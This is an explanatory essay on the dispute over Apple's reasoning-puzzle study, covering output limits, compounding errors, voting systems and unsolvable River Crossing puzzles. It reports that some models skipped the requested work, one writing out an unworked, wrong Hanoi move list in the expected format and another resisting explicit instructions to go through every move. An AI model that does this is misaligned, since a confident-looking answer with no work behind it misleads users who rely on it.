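Ten tokens a move is only an estimate, and models divide text into tokens in different ways. But each added disk doubles the length of the solution, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two changes the number of disks that fit within the limit by only one. Eight disks would exceed the limit only if a model used about 250 tokens on every move, including its working. A model that writes down and checks the position of every disk after every move could conceivably use that many, so the arithmetic alone doesn't fully establish whether the models ran out of room.

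In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on puzzles of up to eight disks. They allowed 30,000 tokens per reply, less than half of what Apple's researchers allowed. No reply reached the limit, yet the models' success rates still fell to nearly zero.

### Lawsen's comment

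The best-known argument that the output limit caused the collapse is *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, the rebuttal dated 10 June 2025. Its first version was titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, nearly the same as the title of Goedecke's post, and listed as authors A. Lawsen of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and "C. Opus" of Anthropic. "C. Opus" was a pen name for the model Claude Opus 4, which Alex Lawsen had used to write the text.

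Lawsen's main complaints were that the Hanoi solutions were longer than the output limit at the sizes where the models failed, that Apple's grading program could not distinguish a model unable to solve a puzzle from one that stopped writing out the moves, and that some river crossings had no solution. He also reported that several models did very well on 15 disks when he asked them for a short program instead of a list of moves, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

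For the first complaint, Lawsen assumed that each move took five tokens and that Apple's format made the model write out the whole sequence again at every step. The total would then grow with the square of the number of moves, as 5 × (2^N − 1)² for N disks. He concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could manage at most seven or eight disks, and o3-mini, which had a limit of 100,000 tokens, eight. The argument looked very strong because these figures are close to where the collapse began.

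The formula is wrong because the prompt asked for one full list per candidate solution, not one per move. Lawsen also misapplied it. By his formula, a seven-disk solution needs about 81,000 tokens, so the largest puzzle that fits into 64,000 tokens has six disks. Yet in Apple's tests, the models solved more than half of the puzzles that needed about as many moves as a seven-disk puzzle.

Lawsen corrected this in a revised version of the comment. There he assumes ten tokens per move, so the total grows in proportion to the number of moves, and finds that the largest puzzle that fits within the output limit has 12 or 13 disks. He acknowledges that the reported collapse comes at fewer disks, so the comment no longer attributes the failures at eight and nine disks to the output limit.

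By then the first version had spread widely as a refutation of Apple's paper. Lawsen explained that he had meant it as a joke, and the AI news site The Decoder reported that he had found its success "kind of scary". Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that a researcher had told him they regularly review conference submissions of about the same quality. Readers therefore could not tell what he had intended as "obvious satire" from papers submitted in earnest.

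The joke continued to mislead people. In November, Shin (2025), writing for a machine-learning reading group in Austin, cited the comment as research from Anthropic and had to publish a correction a few days later. In their October paper, Su and colleagues still gave the quadratic formula and the limit of seven or eight disks that Lawsen had derived from it, but they then noted that the replies in their own tests were much shorter than the formula predicted. For eight disks it predicts about 325,000 tokens, more than ten times the budget that turned out to be enough.

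Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the comment an "error-ridden joke" and likened it to the Sokal hoax, in which the physicist Alan Sokal got a deliberately nonsensical article into a cultural studies journal. He was right that it didn't refute Apple's paper. But a satirist can make a correct point, and according to Shin's correction, the joke worked because it expressed concerns that many researchers share. Apple's researchers conceded some of these concerns in their revision. The complaint about models that stop writing is still in dispute for the Tower of Hanoi.

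### Models that stop before the limit

Lawsen's evidence for this complaint was a reply someone posted on Twitter. The model broke off a Hanoi solution, saying that the pattern continues and that it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen presented this as a model recognising its output limit. But a model that hits the limit produces a very long reply that ends mid-list, whereas this one ended its reply early. If the limit were the cause, token counts would climb to 64,000 and stay there, but Apple's researchers found that they rose and then fell.

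Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, found the same behaviour when he reran the Hanoi test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. From nine disks upward, the model wrote that solving the puzzle by hand would take too many tokens, and it gave the correct algorithm. It then listed moves in the requested format without working through them, and the list was wrong. The newer Claude Opus 4 regularly declined to attempt the manual solution when he gave it the puzzle in Anthropic's chat app.

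This fits with Goedecke's DeepSeek-R1 run, in which the model wrote that listing 1,023 moves by hand was impossible and looked for a shortcut. On smaller puzzles, R1 did work through the moves, but only after a paragraph or two about how tedious this would be, even when Goedecke had explicitly told it to go through the whole sequence. He attributes this to training, since developers train reasoning models to solve problems rather than repeat one procedure thousands of times.

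This behaviour would account for the falling token counts. As long as a model writes out candidate solutions in its working, each added disk roughly doubles their length, so the count rises quickly. Once the model stops writing them out, little remains except some paragraphs discussing the size of the task, and the average count drops even though the puzzle is harder. Apple's researchers saw this drop as a sign of an inherent limit, but Chan, quoted by The Decoder, sees "evidence of good judgment", because a model that recognises a long and error-prone task looks for another way to do it.

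The explanation still doesn't fit the other puzzles well, because their solutions are short enough to write out. Shojaee and colleagues saw token counts rise and then fall in most of their experiments, not only on the Tower of Hanoi, so something else must have shortened the reasoning on the other puzzles.

Apple's researchers replied to the argument about output limits in an appendix to the revised paper. They had recorded the first wrong move in each failed solution, and it came early. With ten disks, the first error typically fell within the first hundred or so of the 1,023 moves. With eight disks, it came at about move 40 or 50 out of 255, which is about 500 tokens into the answer at ten tokens a move.

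This is a convincing reply to the claim that the models ran out of room, because an output limit can cut a list short but cannot put an illegal move at position 40. It is a much weaker reply to Chan, because the Claude outputs he describes also contain early errors. A model that writes down a long list without working it out will probably go wrong near the beginning. Such a list has the requested format, so it would pass Apple's filter and count as a failed attempt at the puzzle.

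Apple's researchers also observed that the models sometimes made their first error before move 50 on a puzzle with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with ten disks. The same procedure solves both puzzles, so they concluded that the models apply what they have learned inconsistently. But a model that worked through the ten-disk puzzle and only guessed at the larger one would produce the same result. To tell these explanations apart, one would have to read the replies at each size and sort the failed attempts by whether the model worked through the moves.

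The eight-disk puzzles are the most informative because Claude failed nearly all of them, and on the evidence so far, neither the output limit nor early stopping explains why. The solution fits into the limit 25 times over. Chan saw Claude skip the working from nine disks upward, and Goedecke's example of a model giving up has ten.

If a model stops early on a larger puzzle, a user who needs 1,023 correct moves and gets a wrong list has a legitimate complaint, whatever the reason. But a run in which the model never tried to write out all 1,023 moves is not evidence for or against the claim that it can't carry them out. Goedecke says his own runs don't show whether R1 could have completed the sequence. He expects that better prompting or some additional training would make a model persist, a prediction others can test.

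### Asking for a few moves at a time

If the length of the answer is the problem, an experimenter can ask for it in parts. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google reasoning model. They showed it the current position of the disks and asked for only the next few moves. Each new request started from the position those moves had produced, until the model solved the puzzle or failed. Each reply could be short, so the model never came near its output limit or had to write a thousand moves at once.

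They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The success rate fell as the puzzles grew, and from about eight disks the model failed consistently, close to where the models Apple tested had collapsed. They concluded that output constraints did not fully explain the original failures and that "cognition limitations" were partly responsible.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, at least for this model. The average number of tokens per request also rose with puzzle size and then fell once the puzzle was too hard, even though the model only ever had to write a few moves at a time. Long lists therefore can't be the only reason that models reason less on larger puzzles. The average covers the requests that the model received before it failed, so it is a rough measure at the sizes where runs ended early.

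The second half is less secure, partly because there was no control. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues compared Gemini, answering a few moves at a time, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, writing whole solutions, and they estimated the scores of those two models by eye from Apple's published charts. Because both the model and the format changed, the comparison can't show whether the shorter requests helped. They helped considerably if Gemini 2.5 Pro would have collapsed at six disks when writing the whole list, but hurt if it would have reached ten. The samples are also small. Ten failures in ten trials make a true success rate above about 26% unlikely, but they don't rule out a lower one.

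Shorter requests also don't shorten the whole task. To solve eight disks, the model still has to get 255 moves right, which takes 51 correct replies in a row if it gives five moves at a time. A model that is very good at each request can therefore still fail most runs.

Finding the next few moves from a given position may even be harder than writing out the full solution. Someone writing out a full Hanoi solution can follow a simple pattern. On every odd-numbered move, the smallest disk goes one peg further in a fixed direction, and every even-numbered move is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk. Following this pattern only requires remembering the direction and the last move. A solver who sees only the current position has to work out where it is in the procedure. It can start with the largest disk, check whether that disk is where it belongs and, if not, work out where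 all the smaller disks have to go before it can move, then do the same for the next disk down. With eight disks, this takes a chain of eight small deductions before the first move of every reply.

Su and colleagues tried a version in which the models could see a full record of their earlier moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 moved one disk at a time by calling a tool, which reported the new position after each move and blocked illegal moves. The models did worse than when they wrote the whole solution in one reply, and their performance collapsed at a smaller number of disks.

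The records show that the models failed by going in loops. They returned to positions they had already visited and often repeated what they had done there. At eight disks, about 40% of the continuations from a revisited position were repeats. Every legal move in the Tower of Hanoi can be undone, so a lost player can move disks back and forth forever without breaking a rule. Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and of a player who picks legal moves at random. As the puzzles grew, the models' choices became less like either player's, which suggests that the models were following a fixed but wrong pattern.

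Su and colleagues infer from this that the models' apparent reasoning is mostly reproducing likely sequences. Their evidence is too weak to support this, because they ran each condition only once and the two models in the interactive test were not reasoning models, which the dispute over Apple's paper is about. Their result does show that keeping track of the disks was not the only obstacle for these two models, because the software did that for them.

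Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found loops in a second experiment, where two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on the puzzle in conversation. The two took turns, and each received the other's latest moves, inferred the current position and proposed the next few. The pair did clearly worse than the single model and began to struggle at four disks, a puzzle with a 15-move solution. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but kept moving back and forth without reaching the goal. Their token use stayed high, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models judged the puzzle to be solvable. A simpler explanation is that the conversations used many tokens because they kept going.

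The results from the conversation are better evidence about the set-up than about the model. Gemini did better on the same puzzles when it worked alone, so the extra failures must come from what the dialogue added, including the need to infer the position from another player's moves. Millière and Rathkopf warn about this sort of auxiliary demand, which the experimenters introduced here in an attempt to help.

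Other researchers have since made the short-request method work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a 20-disk Hanoi puzzle into single moves. It asks for each move several times, discards replies that show signs of trouble, and accepts a move once it leads the alternatives by a set number of votes. The system solved the puzzle, which takes more than one million moves, without a mistake. This is consistent with Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure at eight disks, because the voting catches errors that a single model would have made. But it shows that such failures in a stepwise test don't establish a limit on stepwise solving in general.

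*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates answer length from puzzle size more cleanly by using the same ten-disk puzzle throughout and asking for only the first few moves in some tests and longer stretches in others. The prompt gives an explicit rule for finding each move, and random labels on the disks keep the model from reciting a memorised solution. Even the full list of moves would take only about 10,000 tokens, and the failures followed the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate along the way.

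## Can nearly perfect steps still add up to total failure?

Yes, a model that gets one move in a thousand wrong will solve most seven-disk Hanoi puzzles but almost no twelve-disk ones, even though the model is the same. Output limits don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at eight disks, so compounding errors are the next explanation to consider. They account for a good part of what Apple's researchers saw, but not all of it.

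### One mistake in a thousand

The per-step error rate is the chance that a model gets one step of a long procedure wrong. Suppose that each step is right with probability p, and that a mistake on one step doesn't affect the chance of a mistake on the next. Then the first two steps are both right with probability p × p, and all M steps of a solution are right with probability p^M.

| Disks | Moves | Success with 1 wrong move in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
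|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% | 95% |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 0% | 36% | 90% |
| 11 | 2,047 | about 0% | 13% | 81% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

The drop looks like a cliff partly because Apple's charts plot success against the number of disks. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate. Squaring 0.99 hardly changes it, but squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, and squaring that gives 0.02. If the charts plotted success against moves, the same figures would make a smooth curve with no threshold. Progress also looks slow on the disk axis, because a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes gets only about three disks further.

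Lawsen's comment on the Apple study contains the same calculation for tokens. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens, about the length of a ten-disk solution, without a mistake. At ten tokens a move, this corresponds to the table's column for one error in a thousand moves.

Lawsen did this calculation to object to it, arguing that it treats models as unable to recognise their own limitations and adapt to them. The objection is fair for the reasoning before the final answer, where a model can check a candidate solution and start again, so p should be the chance that a move is right after any checking. It is less persuasive for the final list, because a model can't delete a move it has already written. Apple's researchers accepted longer solutions, so a legal detour does no harm, but a single illegal move ends the attempt.

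### Strict scoring and sudden change

Apple's simulator used all-or-nothing scoring, so a list with one illegal move among 1,023 scored the same as a list of nonsense. This kind of scoring hides partial progress. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of error on each move, the average number of correct moves before its first mistake rises from 119 at seven disks to 640 at ten and 982 at twelve, while its success rate falls from 88% to 2%.

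A similar point arose in an earlier dispute over abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly as language models grew, with small models scoring near zero on a task and larger ones doing well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric often produced the suddenness. If a five-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, a model that improves from 60% to 90% accuracy on each digit goes from 8% to 59% on the whole answer. Scores that gave credit for partly correct answers showed smoother improvement. Apple's study differs in that it lengthens the task for the same model, rather than comparing models with different values of p on a task of fixed length.

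Defenders of emergence replied that people usually want the whole answer, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, whose voting system completed a 20-disk puzzle, defends strict scoring in a similar way. Meyerson and colleagues accept that many real tasks can survive a few errors, but they point out that some safety-critical systems can't. Strict scoring is reasonable for judging whether someone can rely on the output, but it is a poor way to find out whether an ability has disappeared, because we would expect the score to fall steeply even if the ability stayed constant.

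Some researchers still infer why a model fails from the shape of its accuracy curve. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, including the Tower of Hanoi. They hypothesised that a model using a genuine algorithm would get worse gradually as puzzles grew, while one relying on pattern matching would collapse abruptly. But they also give the p^M formula for Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse, and that formula does not depend on whether the solver uses an algorithm.

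A related problem is that Utsho and colleagues place the threshold for collapse at the size where the success rate falls most steeply. Every falling curve is steepest somewhere, so this definition gives a threshold even for a model with a constant error rate per move. For a model that gets one Hanoi move in a thousand wrong, the threshold is at ten disks.

### Does a constant error rate fit Apple's results?

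The squaring rule can be tested by using the success rate at one size to predict the rate at the next. DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% at eight disks. Squaring that predicts about 3% at nine disks, where R1 scored zero. A model with a 3% success rate has a roughly even chance of failing all of about 22 attempts. Taking the square root instead predicts 43% at seven disks, a little below the success rate of more than 50% that Shojaee and colleagues report for puzzles of about 100 moves. A steady error rate of about two moves in 300 is enough to explain this model's collapse.

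A constant error rate per move doesn't explain Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results. Marcus read its score at seven disks as just under 80%, which predicts about 60% at eight, yet Claude solved almost none of the eight-disk puzzles. Even if its true rate at seven disks were only 50%, the prediction for eight would be 25%, and a model with that success rate would solve at most one puzzle in 25 attempts less than 1% of the time. Something other than the number of moves must have changed between seven and eight disks.

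The position of the first wrong move is a second test. If every move carries the same risk, the first mistake should come at about the same point whatever the puzzle's size, provided the puzzle is long enough that a mistake is nearly certain. A model that gets one move in a hundred wrong will make its first mistake around move 100, on average, whether the puzzle has ten disks or twelve. With eight disks the average is about 79, because the puzzle takes only 255 moves.

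The first errors that Shojaee and colleagues recorded don't follow this pattern. They came at around move 100 with ten disks, but at around move 50 or earlier with eight and twelve. The researchers took this as a sign that models apply what they have learned inconsistently.

A single attempt at each puzzle size is too little evidence for this inference. At one error in a hundred moves, about 40% of attempts fail within the first 50 moves and 37% get past move 100, so one early failure at twelve disks and one late failure at ten would not be surprising. Averages are better evidence. The average of 25 such attempts would typically be off by about 20 moves, so a gap of more than 50 between the averages for two puzzle sizes is probably not luck.

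The two kinds of evidence are also inconsistent. If Claude typically goes wrong around move 50 on eight disks, it makes a mistake on about one move in 50. At that rate it would solve only 8% of seven-disk puzzles and about half of five-disk puzzles, but it solved more than half of the seven-disk puzzles and nearly all of the five-disk ones. Its error rate per move must therefore have been much higher at eight disks than at seven.

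Apple's researchers also found that the position of the first error varied more for reasoning models than for ordinary ones, although the reasoning models got further on average. They suggest that reasoning is less stable. But if a model is equally likely to make an error at every step, the spread of its first errors is about as large as their average position, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will also have more scattered first errors. Greater variation is a sign of instability only if it exceeds the spread expected from a constant error rate.

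The failures in River Crossing don't come from rare errors adding up over many steps. With three pairs, the models first went wrong at about move 4 of 11, which suggests an error on roughly one crossing in four. The formula can reproduce the failure, since 0.75^11 is 4%, but only if the steps are far from perfect.

### Removing the randomness

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be drawn, and at a temperature of zero the software always takes the most probable token. One criticism that Shojaee and colleagues answered in their revision was that a long solution requires thousands of draws, so at least one is bound to pick a wrong token by chance.

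They tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 on their own servers at a temperature of zero, and it collapsed sooner. R1 failed at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random sampling. In Blocks World it failed at four blocks. With random sampling, it had scored 44.1% there and hadn't collapsed until 30 blocks. They concluded that random sampling was not the main cause of the collapse.

The experiment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't rule out a steady rate of mistakes. A model can rank the wrong token first at one position in several hundred, and it will then write that token even if sampling involves no randomness. Those positions depend on the details of the preceding text, so the mistakes would look random across many puzzles. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, on single Hanoi moves at a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling nearly deterministic,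 and it still made mistakes.

At a temperature of zero, the model makes no random draws, so 25 attempts at the same prompt are close to one attempt repeated 25 times. The result for each puzzle size is then little more than a single pass or fail, and a model that succeeds 18% of the time will usually fail a single trial. R1 solved the four-block puzzle nearly half the time with random draws, so its failure at a temperature of zero probably reflects one bad line of reasoning that it followed every time.

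### Errors that build up

The simple formula assumes that the hundredth move is as easy as the first. This may be false in a single long reply, because the model has to work with everything it has already written. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli tested the assumption on eight tasks, including Hanoi, arithmetic and list reversal, using about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models from 2025. They report that a constant, independent error rate does not fit the results well.

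Raju and Netrapalli's alternative starts from attention, which a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In tasks like these, the model needs only a few earlier tokens at each step and should ignore the rest. They suppose that it always gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that the resulting distortions add up as the text grows. The model writes a wrong token when the total distortion passes a threshold.

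This leads to a formula with two adjustable numbers: r, which measures the noise, and q, which is roughly the number of wrong answers that compete with the right one. When q is 2, the success rate for a task of length c is 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If this formula and a constant error rate both give 63% success at some length, then at half that length the success rate is 98% with accumulating errors and 80% with a constant error rate, and at twice that length it is 22% and 40%. A model whose errors accumulate therefore stays almost perfect up to greater lengths, but its success rate then falls faster.

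This version of the formula comes closer to Claude's results but still overestimates them. If Claude solved 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, the formula predicts that it would solve about 33% of the eight-disk puzzles. A constant error rate predicts 64%, and in Apple's test Claude solved almost none.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula did not work at all for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they wrote a prompt that made it follow one method throughout, its results fitted the curve. This may be relevant to the Hanoi puzzles, because a model that works through the moves on small puzzles and tries something else on larger ones, as Goedecke and Chan described, would also break any smooth curve. However, Chan saw Claude do this only with nine or more disks, so the drop at eight remains unexplained.

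The good fit doesn't establish the mechanism, because both numbers are free to vary for each model and task. Raju and Netrapalli also acknowledge that a version with uncorrelated distortions, which build up more slowly, fits about as well. Their practical test is more direct evidence that irrelevant tokens matter. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model than Pro, to multiply numbers by first rewriting them as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place. Flash multiplied more accurately this way than Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

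### A million moves without a mistake

Asking for one move per reply should help if long replies make errors more likely, and voting should remove most of the remaining errors if they are random. Meyerson and colleagues built their 20-disk system on these two ideas. They used GPT-4.1 mini, which had to give both the next move and the resulting position, and they accepted an answer once it led by three votes.

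Voting makes a perfect run far more likely. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The chance of accepting the right answer is then 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so a run of 1,048,575 moves has a 99.9% chance of being perfect, compared with about one in 10^455 without voting.

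The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The run still required more than three million model calls, since every move needed at least three votes. Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, because it had the lowest expected cost among the proprietary models they compared. They estimate that this choice saved thousands of dollars.

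The software also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Most replies were shorter and had an error rate of around one in a thousand, but beyond about 700 tokens the rate rose to around one in ten. Meyerson and colleagues observed that once a model got confused, it tended to over-analyse the position at length.

Two of their measurements test the constant-error model. The error rate for single moves stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. They also ran the model twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong twice. So for Hanoi, the assumption that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate is close to the truth when each move gets its own prompt. The full run did contain a few unusually difficult moves, one of which needed 18 rounds of voting.

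The prompt gave GPT-4.1 mini the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the software divided the puzzle into steps, kept the record and counted the votes. The model never had to decide how to approach the puzzle or keep track of it over a long reply. Meyerson and colleagues designed it this way to study how reliably a model carries out instructions, separately from whether it can devise a plan. Their result shows that a very long procedure can succeed despite small random mistakes, but not that any model could have written the million moves in one reply.

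### Steps that a model keeps getting wrong

Voting fails if a model makes the same mistake every time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in Checker Jumping, another of Apple's four puzzles. They gave the models a direct strategy, listing the kinds of dead-end position and telling them that any legal move that avoids these is safe. This is a better test of following instructions than the backtracking search that Apple's researchers supplied.

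On Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On Checker Jumping it made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers a side it got a few particular steps wrong more than half the time. With single-step prompts and voting, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. More votes would not have helped, because most of the votes on those few steps were wrong.

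When o4-mini wrote out the new board, it tended to leave one checker out of a long row of identical ones, while the newer GPT-5.2 tended to add one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers, as the disks in Hanoi are numbered, would reduce these errors, but they did not test this. If they are right, part of this limit comes from the notation rather than the puzzle. The difficult steps also differed from model to model, which suggests that the puzzle itself does not make particular steps hard for every solver.

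Starting a little earlier sometimes fixed the problem. At 15 checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started from the position just before that step, and in every sample when it started two moves further back and wrote out the moves in between. Pushkin and Abbé used this in their own system, which asks for eight moves ahead whenever the votes disagree. With it, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 13 checkers a side, and GPT-5.2 solved 80% with 17, which takes 323 moves. At 13 a side, o4-mini used about seven million tokens per puzzle, some fifteen times as many as with single-step prompts and no voting.

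The models that Apple tested had collapsed at four checkers a side, or 24 moves. The comparison is loose, because Pushkin and Abbé used newer models and supplied the strategy and the step-by-step structure. Still, the point where Apple's test models collapsed was clearly not the limit of what language models can do with that puzzle.

### Newer models

Tests of more recent models still show collapses when the models have to produce a whole solution unaided. Utsho and colleagues included GPT-5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, and report that success often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain problem size. Their paper deserves some caution because it lists parameter counts that the developers of closed models have not published, including about 1.8 trillion for GPT-5 Pro.

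*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for two leading models on problems built from circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, the models got about 1% of the deep problems right. Every request completed, so failed calls can't explain the score. But the researchers scored only exact matches and took most of their samples at the greater depths. A model could score 1% at those depths either because a small, steady error rate adds up over a long problem or because it lost track entirely.

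## Were some of the puzzles impossible to solve?

Some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. The June version of the paper by Shojaee and colleagues included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. This explains the zero scores on the largest puzzles but not the collapse in performance, because the models had already failed at three pairs, which is solvable. Output limits and accumulated slips also explain less about River Crossing than about any of the other puzzles, because its solutions are short and the models usually went wrong by about the fourth crossing.

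### Why a boat for three cannot carry six pairs across

Everyone starts on the left bank. The proof relies on the rules that the boat cannot cross empty and that no actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The rule about agents permits only two kinds of position. If there are agents on both banks, every actor is with at least one agent and so must be with their own, which means each bank holds only complete pairs. Otherwise, all the agents are on one bank and the actors can be anywhere.

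The boat holds three, so the six agents can't all cross at once, and some crossing must be the first to leave agents on both banks. Any agents then on the right bank came over in that boatload, so the right bank has at most three agents and at most three pairs.

Someone has to bring the boat back. An actor who returns alone lands among other people's agents, and an agent who returns alone leaves their actor with the other agents. All the agents on the right could return together, but that undoes the split. Otherwise, one complete pair has to return, since two pairs don't fit in the boat. That leaves at most two pairs on the right and at least four on the left.

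The boat can now take one pair over again, which gains nothing. To make progress, it would have to take all the remaining agents at once and leave their actors behind. That would be legal because no agents would be left on that bank, but there are at least four agents and the boat has only three seats.

With N pairs, at least N − 2 agents are waiting at this point, so the puzzle can be solved only if N − 2 is at most 3, which means five pairs or fewer. The same argument for a boat with k seats, where k is 2 or 3, gives a maximum of 2k − 1 pairs. This limit doesn't apply to a boat for four, because two pairs can cross and one can return, so each round trip moves one more pair across and any number can cross.

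Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, gives the same limits: a boat for two is enough for up to three pairs, four or five pairs need a boat for three, and six or more need a boat for four. She also lists the positions a solver can reach when the boat is too small. With six pairs and a boat for three, there are 17, counting only the number of actors and agents on each bank and the boat's location, and the goal is not among them.

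Limits of this kind were noticed centuries ago. The puzzle first appeared around the year 800 in a collection by the scholar Alcuin, as a problem about three jealous husbands and their wives. According to Efimova, the mathematician Luca Pacioli had noticed by the early 16th century that four or five couples need a boat that holds three people.

An evaluator who knew none of this history could still have checked the puzzles. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) describes an algebraic method that counts the solutions to a crossing puzzle without listing them, so a count of zero proves the puzzle is impossible. For six pairs, a short program can search every arrangement almost instantly, because twelve people and a boat, each on one of two banks, can be arranged in only 8,192 ways. Following Anthropic's advice to write a reference solution for every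 task would also have exposed the problem, because the impossible puzzles have no solution.

### What the impossible puzzles did to the results

The appendix to the June version of Apple's paper describes a three-person boat for puzzles of up to five pairs, but the experiments used the same boat for larger puzzles, which cannot be solved with it. The simulator gave credit only for a complete legal solution, so a perfect solver would have scored zero on these puzzles, as the models did.

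The mistake came to public attention through a rebuttal that Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus 4. A note in the rebuttal says that Lawsen, not the model, noticed it. Lawsen writes that the models scored zero "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". He is right that the grader couldn't reward such a reply. The prompt asked how the group should cross and required a full list of moves, which left no room for the answer "they can't". But the rebuttal doesn't quote any model that recognised the impossibility, and a model that submitted an illegal crossing without noticing the problem would also have scored zero.

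The impossible puzzles affected the error data as well as the accuracy chart. The June version combined the positions of the models' first errors across all sizes of each puzzle. If a puzzle has no solution, any list of moves that gets everyone across must break a rule, so part of the River Crossing data included errors that no solver could have avoided.

Shojaee and colleagues conceded the point in the revised version by stopping at five pairs, although they didn't say outright that the earlier puzzles were unsolvable. They then relied mainly on the three-pair puzzle, which takes 11 crossings to solve. Critics had argued that River Crossing offers more choices at each move than the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues replied that at these sizes its search space is "vastly smaller" than that of Hanoi with eight disks.

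River Crossing does have far fewer legal positions than Tower of Hanoi. Six people can be split between two banks in 64 ways, only 22 of them legal, while eight disks have 6,561 legal arrangements on three pegs. A model with 64,000 tokens could write out every legal River Crossing position many times over, so it had plenty of room to solve the puzzle by search. These counts are weaker evidence of which puzzle is harder, because someone who knows the Hanoi procedure never has to search.

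Dropping the impossible puzzles was a reasonable correction, but they could also have tested whether a model can recognize that a puzzle has no solution. The prompt could have said that some puzzles might be impossible, and the grader could have accepted "impossible" as the right answer for those.

### A retest on puzzles that have solutions

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who also ran the stepwise Hanoi test, repeated River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. They kept Apple's prompts with minor changes, varied the boat from two seats to four and the group from two pairs to 100, and ran each combination ten times.

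Gemini did well on nearly all of them. It had little difficulty with two or three pairs in a boat for two, and it reliably solved the largest puzzle, 100 pairs in a boat for four. The exceptions were four and five pairs in a boat for three, which used the most tokens and had the lowest success rates. Five pairs was the harder of the two.

The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds. Two pairs cross, one pair returns, and the solver repeats this until only two pairs are left, who then cross together. That takes 98 round trips and one last crossing, or 197 moves. Everyone stays with their own partner throughout, so no position comes close to breaking the rule. Once a model has found this pattern, it only has to write it out with the right names. Apple's researchers had defended stopping at five pairs by arguing that a boat for four makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning,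 and this solution supports their argument.

"The Illusion of Thinking" also concluded that reasoning models are bad at carrying out long procedures exactly, but Gemini completed a River Crossing puzzle that took nearly 200 moves. The same model consistently failed at Hanoi from about eight disks, which takes 255 moves, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. The two solutions are similar in length, so the difficulty must come mostly from what each move requires. In River Crossing with a boat for four, the same moves repeat with different names, while in Hanoi the solver has to keep track of where every disk is.

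Five pairs with a boat for three can cross in as few as 11 trips, but the solution has to pass through a bottleneck. Three actors must be on the right bank with no agents. Their three agents then join them in one trip, one pair returns, and the three agents now on the left cross together, leaving three actors behind. If only two pairs have reached the right bank when one pair returns, there are four agents on the left and the boat can't take them all. With four pairs in total, getting two across before one returns is enough, so the solver has more ways through.

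The classic puzzle of three pairs and a boat for two has the same kind of bottleneck and also takes 11 crossings, yet Gemini solved it easily. The five-pair puzzle may be harder because it has more positions, with 94 legal ways to distribute the people instead of 22. Familiarity may also have helped Gemini with the classic version, which people have been publishing for twelve centuries. The retest can't separate these explanations.

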